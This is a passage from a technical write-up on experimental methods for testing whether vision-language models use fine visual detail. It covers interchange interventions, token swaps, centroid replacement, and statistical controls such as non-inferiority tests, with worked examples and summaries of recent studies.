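### Choosing tasks and settings afterwards

Choosing a setting after seeing its results creates a similar problem. Suppose an experimenter tries nine settings on 132 questions, and each setting changes 20 answers, with each change equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then $\sqrt{20}/132$, or 3.4 points. If the nine results were independent, the best would show an average gain of about 5 points even though no setting helped. Real settings tend to produce similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller.

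Grouping tasks by outcome has the same effect. Paruchuri and colleagues call forensic detection, visual similarity and art style "text-competes" tasks because contrastive decoding helped most on them. The larger average gain for this group therefore follows partly from its definition, as the researchers acknowledge.

The visual cost has less of this problem because full replacement has no strength to adjust. The choice of layer matters much more. The visual cost for Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls so steeply between layers 12 and 16 that anyone who chose the layer after seeing the results could support almost either conclusion. An experimenter could avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the layer and another to measure the visual cost.

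### When a drop isn't significant

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a drop in accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same.

The uncertainty in the 1.4-point visual loss depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 77 of the 771 answers changed between right and wrong, the 95 percent interval would run from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.6. If 154 changed, it would run from a gain of 1.8 to a loss of 4.6. Neither result would be statistically significant, but a loss of 4.6 points would be about 17 percent of the model's margin above chance. These intervals don't include the variation between centroid banks.

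To show that a drop is negligible, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then check that the plausible range for the drop lies entirely below that limit. This is called a non-inferiority test. Suppose the limit is 2 points, replacement switches one answer in ten from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the true drop is zero. At the usual 5 percent level, the experimenter would need about 1,550 questions for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 2-point drop, twice as many as the six BLINK tasks provide.

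## Swapping visual details and combining the controls

Most of the tests described so far remove something from the visual tokens and count the wrong answers, but the removal can also cause wrong answers by damaging the model's processing in general. An experimenter can instead replace the tokens with ones from a different image. For example, if the original photograph shows a red bus, the new tokens can come from a copy edited to make the bus blue. A model that uses the colour should now answer "blue", whereas damage alone should produce "green" or "white" about as often as "blue".

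### An interchange intervention step by step

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. For the bus question with its four options, the steps are:

1. Make two images that differ only in the colour of the bus, and check that the model answers correctly for both.
2. Run the model on the blue bus (the source) and record its visual tokens at the chosen layer.
3. Run the model on the red bus (the target), with the same question, as far as that layer.
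4. Overwrite each visual token of the target with the source token at the same position.
5. Run the remaining layers and read off the answer.
6. Repeat with many pairs, in both directions, and count how often the answer becomes the one that the source image dictates.

In symbols, the new answer is

$$\hat{y} = f\big(x;\; h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x')\big)$$

where $x$ is the target, $x'$ is the source and $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors that the experimenter overwrites at layer $\ell$.

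Suppose the swap changes 60 of 100 answers. If damage spread these changes evenly over the three wrong options, about 20 would be "blue". If 57 are "blue" and 3 are "green" or "white", damage probably explains one or two of the 57. With only two options, every error matches the source, so the experimenter would need to show that far more than half of the answers change.

### Moving an object's position

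*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests how five models keep track of where things are. The simplest images show three coloured squares in a row, and the model must complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

Suppose an image shows a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right. The researchers took a second image with red and blue swapped. They copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second image to the left of the first, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the second to the right of the first. Each colour stayed in its original place in the first image, but the red tokens now came from a square on the right and the blue tokens from one on the left. A model that uses position information in those tokens should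 answer "blue" instead of "red".

Most models were tested on 100 pairs per setting and direction. When the swap included both the squares and the strips of background around them, Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer to the other colour. The swap had this effect at the input to the language model and at every layer up to about layer 23 of 28. Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

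Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has the same number of layers. Swapping its visual tokens at layer 20 had an effect, so its text tokens hadn't already copied everything they needed by layer 16. But these prompts didn't list the possible answers, and Salazar and colleagues found that listing them makes a model rely more on its text tokens. Copying could still explain more of the BLINK results than of these swapping results.

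### Why swapping only the object's tokens can fail

In Qwen2-VL-7B, each square covered a 2-by-2 block of tokens in a 12-by-12 grid. Cui and colleagues trained probes to recover a square's position from those four tokens, then applied the probes to the background tokens. The probes gave the same position along a whole strip of the image. The vision encoder had spread the position information beyond the squares, so the background tokens still contained the original order after only the squares' tokens were swapped.

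In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced this spread through the vision encoders of LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. They built 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points and paired them with 3,968 questions about the number of points, their coordinates, distances, extremes and averages. They then swapped vectors between plots that differed only minimally.

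At the encoder's first layer, swapping only the tokens that contained data points always produced the source plot's answer. This was guaranteed, because a swap before any attention amounts to replacing the image. In deeper layers, these tokens mattered less relative to the others. Swapping all of a layer's tokens worked better than swapping only the data-point tokens or only the others. A point's exact coordinates are also closer to fine detail than the order of three squares is, because two plots can look almost the same when they differ by only one unit on one axis.

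A study of causal tracing seems to agree, but its evidence is weaker. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, first tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They added noise to the image, then restored the original vector at one position and layer. The share of the lost score that this recovers is

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

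If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.27, then Γ is 0.7. Over 100 examples, the correlation between Γ and a token's overlap with the object in the caption was only 0.062. In six larger models, with two other kinds of corruption, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

The overlap measure makes these correlations hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues describe one token, with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, as barely overlapping the object, but it could lie entirely inside the box. They also found influential tokens with no overlap, which is better evidence that information spreads. A fairer measure would be the share of each patch that lies inside the box.

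Restoring a clean vector shows that the vector helps the model recover from noise, but unlike swapping a detail, it doesn't show whether the model needs the object's colour, its outline or something else.

A swap can also miss visual information that enters the model at other layers. Cui and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the input vectors alone had no effect, while swapping strips from layer 1 onwards changed the answer. We would expect this from a model that feeds visual information into several early layers.

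Backup mechanisms are another complication. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100 to 60 percent. That is still above the 33 percent expected by chance, so the language model had evidently recovered some of the order itself. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens did change the answers, at layers 11 to 20. Pixtral-12B seemed to depend on this second mechanism even with intact images, and its accuracy was only 55 percent.

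To test whether a detail matters, an experimenter should therefore start by swapping all the visual tokens. Narrower swaps can then show where the information is, but the model may still use the object even if swapping only the object's own tokens doesn't change its output.

### When the source answer is also the default

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied images that conflict with general knowledge, such as a blue banana. They ran each of nine models on 100 such images and inserted hidden states from a version in the usual colour, such as a yellow banana. They inserted these at roughly the layer where the visible colour first overtakes the usual one in logit-lens readings, which was 36 to 71 percent of the way through the models. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the visible colour to the usual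 one.

| Model | All tokens swapped | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across the nine models, swapping all tokens changed 60 to 84 percent of answers, and swapping only the last one changed 0 to 1 percent. The first result gives little information about how the models work, because overwriting every position replaces everything that the later layers receive. The model then has to begin its answer as it would for the yellow banana.

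The image-only result is more informative because most answers changed even though the text tokens still contained whatever they had copied from the blue banana. The models were therefore still taking the colour mainly from the visual tokens at that depth. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the image-only swap had 70 percent of the full effect, so the text tokens probably held some of the colour information too.

However, a model would probably also say "yellow" about a banana if it had lost the colour information. Erasing the blue could therefore produce the same change as inserting the yellow, so this swap is not much better than a removal. The opposite swap, from a blue banana into a yellow one, would be more convincing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the usual colour to the visible one, and take this as evidence that the effect works in only one direction.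 But the inserted states came from ordinary images, so these swaps could not have inserted blue.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, dealt with this problem by using two sources for each target. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B coloured shapes in four quadrants and asked how many shapes of a given colour one quadrant contained. The answer was always 0, 1 or 2. They recoloured shapes in each image to make two sources, one for each of the other two counts, so a default answer could match one source but not both.

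The researchers let the model start reasoning in text, then replaced, at every layer, the vectors that attention reads from the image positions. Vectors from either source made that source's count more common in the model's answers, but only if the model hadn't yet written down the relevant colours. Once it had, it apparently no longer needed the image for that question, although the researchers point out that it may simply have settled on an answer already.

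Osaka and colleagues also included two controls. Putting an image's own vectors back gave exactly the same text in all 59 runs they checked. Recolouring a shape in a different quadrant, which left the correct answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, with an interval from a 2.3-point gain to a 4.6-point loss. Damage from the swap itself therefore can't easily explain why the answers moved towards each source's count.

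### What a successful swap leaves open

Even a well-controlled swap transfers everything that differs between the two images. Recolouring a bus may also change its brightness or its reflection in a window, or leave faint traces of editing. If the model's answer changes, any of these differences could have contributed.

The swap also leaves the model with visual tokens from one image and text tokens from another. Osaka and colleagues therefore interpret their results as sensitivity to a particular replacement, not as a measure of how much the model normally uses the image. Swapping whole vectors avoids the problem Grant and colleagues identified with swapping single coordinates, but the combination of vectors across positions may still be unusual.

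Another limitation is that Cui and colleagues ran their swaps only on pairs that the model answered correctly, so the results give no direct evidence about its errors.

The main limitation of these swaps, for centroid replacement, is that they all replace whole tokens, including whatever a centroid would preserve. A map of 256 centroids could preserve both the order of three squares and the colour of a banana. These studies show that models use visual tokens, sometimes until late in the network, but not that they use the residuals.

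### A combined test

An experimenter could test the residuals by combining swaps with the other controls. Suppose each photograph shows a bus with a small badge on its side, and comes in several versions that differ only in the badge's shape, which is a circle, triangle, square or star. The fine question asks for the shape of the badge, and the coarse question asks which quarter of the same image the bus is in. Both questions have four options.

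| Part of the test | What the experimenter does | Confound it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired images | Changes only the badge | Guessing from the scene or the wording |
| Fine and coarse questions | Asks both about every image | Damage that affects all answers |
| Several layers | Repeats the test from the first layer to the last | Detail that text tokens copied earlier |
| Several values of K | Uses, say, 64, 256 and 2,048 centroids | Detail that survives in the centroids |
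| Identity replacement | Puts each token back unchanged | Errors in the replacement code |
| Equal-norm moves | Moves each token just as far in a random direction | The size of the change |
| Same-cluster exchange | Swaps residuals between tokens with the same centroid | Unnatural averaged vectors |

Researchers have already used several of these parts. Du and colleagues asked about both an altered and an unaltered object in each pair, and the Token Replacement Test includes identity replacement. None of the studies described here combines all the parts for centroid replacement, so the rest of this design is a proposal.

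Pairing makes guessing easy to detect. A model that ignores the badge gives the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right. The experimenter can require both answers to be correct for a pair to count.

Swaps should be tested at layers throughout the model. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) traced how three models judge whether an image and prompt are safe. Swapping the tokens over a changed part of the image was effective in earlier layers, but the effect faded almost to zero before swaps at the final position became effective.

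Testing many layers also calls for correcting for multiple tests. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for swaps of the final prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, across all 36 layers and 197 pairs of counting images. It repeats the swap for 12 pairs with unrelated images that match on the prompt, the topic and both counts.

### Exchanging residuals within a cluster

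Suppose tokens $i$ and $j$ have the same nearest centroid $\mu$, with residuals $r_i$ and $r_j$. Giving token $i$ the other's residual produces

$$x_i' = \mu + r_j = x_j$$

which is just the other token's vector. The exchange therefore never creates an averaged or shortened vector. Every vector is one that the model really produced, and the map of centroids stays the same. Only the detail within each cluster changes.

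The experimenter could use this exchange in two ways. The first is to take each replacement from an unrelated image. This removes the original detail, as full centroid replacement does, but keeps the vectors natural. If centroid replacement lowered the score by 20 points and the exchange lowered it by 5, most of the 20-point drop would probably come from making the vectors unnatural. If both lowered it by about 20, lost detail would be the more likely cause, although the inserted detail could also mislead the model.

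These replacements should come from about the same position in the other image, because Cui and colleagues found that even background tokens contain information about position. They shouldn't come from the original image, because exchanging tokens among similar parts of a red bus, for example, would leave it red.

The second way takes the replacement residual from the same position in the paired image, wherever the two tokens have the same nearest centroid. The centroids still match the original photograph, but the swapped residuals come from the version with a star instead of a circle. If the answer changes to "star", the model relies on detail within the clusters. This swap could reveal reliance that a removal test misses when centroids and residuals normally support the same answer.

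If the badge changes a token's nearest centroid, the second exchange has to skip that token. If the answer then stays the same, the reason may be only that the exchange skipped the important tokens, so the experimenter should report how many were skipped. A smaller K would put more of the difference into the residuals.

### The contrast

The main result would be a single contrast. Let $C$ be the accuracy cost of centroid replacement and $R$ the cost of equal-norm random moves. Then

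$$D = (C_{\text{fine}} - R_{\text{fine}}) - (C_{\text{coarse}} - R_{\text{coarse}})$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Fine questions | Coarse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy (%) | 80 | 92 |
| After equal-norm moves (%) | 74 | 87 |
| After centroid replacement (%) | 60 | 85 |
| Control cost (points) | 6 | 5 |
| Centroid cost (points) | 20 | 7 |
| Centroid cost minus control cost (points) | 14 | 2 |

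This gives (20 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 12 points. Subtracting the control losses removes the effect of moving the vectors that far. The 2 points left on coarse questions estimate the harm that centroids do for other reasons, such as being too short or too similar. The remaining 12 points estimate the loss from removing fine detail.

The intact accuracies cancel out because each difference equals accuracy after the random moves minus accuracy after centroid replacement. Here the result is (74 − 60) − (87 − 85) = 12, as before. The intact accuracies still matter for interpretation, since accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall.

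Suppose there are 400 images, and whether the model answers correctly differs between the two interventions on 20 percent of fine questions and 10 percent of coarse ones. If the differences on the two kinds of question are unrelated, the 95 percent interval for $D$ would run from about 7 to 17 points.

The contrast assumes that general damage lowers accuracy equally on both kinds of question. This could easily be wrong, because models often answer fine questions with smaller margins, so the same disturbance would change more of those answers. The experimenter should choose coarse questions with similar intact accuracy and margins; the match in the invented example isn't quite close enough. Recalculating $D$ with the same-cluster exchange instead of centroid replacement would also help. A similar value would make damage from averaged vectors an unlikely explanation.

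### Which results would support each reading

The table shows what each of the three readings predicts. The last two rows refer to ordinary interchange interventions at a late layer, such as layer 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measurement | Coarse content suffices | Detail is encoded but unused | Detail is used before the tested layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy on fine questions | High | Near chance | High |
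| Probe for the badge's shape | Succeeds even on centroids | Succeeds on intact tokens | Succeeds in early layers |
| Contrast $D$ | Near zero, but larger with few centroids | Near zero at every layer and K | Large in early layers, near zero later |
| Late swap of all visual tokens | Answer follows the source | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Late swap of text tokens | Little effect | Little effect | Answer follows the source |

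The first column may look odd because the fine questions are supposed to require detail. If the model answers them correctly from centroids, the badge's shape doesn't count as fine detail for that centroid bank, even if it looks like fine detail to a person. To learn whether coarse content is enough for an existing benchmark, the experimenter would have to apply the same interventions to that benchmark's questions.

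Swapping all visual tokens at a late layer would help explain why replacement reduces Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance less at layer 16 than at layer 12. If the answer still follows the source at layer 16 but swapping only the residuals has no effect, the later layers are using the visual tokens in a simplified form. If neither swap has an effect but swapping the text tokens does, the detail has probably already been copied into the text tokens.

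Testing the second reading requires running the late swap on the coarse questions as a comparison. If swapping in tokens from a photograph with the bus in a different quarter of the image changes the coarse answer, the model is still using its visual tokens but failing to use the badge.

The detail might also matter only on other tasks. $D$ would then be near zero when the model chooses among four shapes but large when it must describe the badge or copy a serial number from it. If $D$ is large at the tested layer and the exchange with the paired image changes answers to match the source, the model relies on fine detail there, and the three explanations for a small $D$ do not apply.

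### What a convincing null result needs

If $D$ is close to zero, the experimenter has to show that the test could have detected reliance on detail. This requires a positive control, a case where the detail certainly matters. Document reading would work for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the model's score on that task collapsed under replacement at layer 16. If the same code and centroid bank didn't reproduce that collapse, a null result on badges would not be evidence that the model ignores their detail.

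But such a large effect doesn't show that the test can detect a small one. To check this, the experimenter could insert the wrong badge's tokens in a random 5 percent of the images, at a layer where this reliably changes the answer. Accuracy on the fine questions that the model normally gets right should then drop by nearly 5 points, and the test should detect that drop.

As in any non-inferiority test, the experimenter must also fix the smallest effect of interest in advance. If that is 3 points, the upper end of the plausible range for $D$ must be below 3. In a small sample, finding no changed answers isn't enough. Osaka and colleagues give the upper 95 percent limit for the true rate of change when no answers change in $n$ independent examples as $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 3.6 percent for 100 examples.

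Suppose the true value of $D$ is zero, and the two interventions differ in correctness on 10 percent of both fine and coarse questions. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the experimenter would need about 1,400 images for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 3-point effect. Du and colleagues' 128 recoloured pairs are probably the closest existing material, but they would be far too few.
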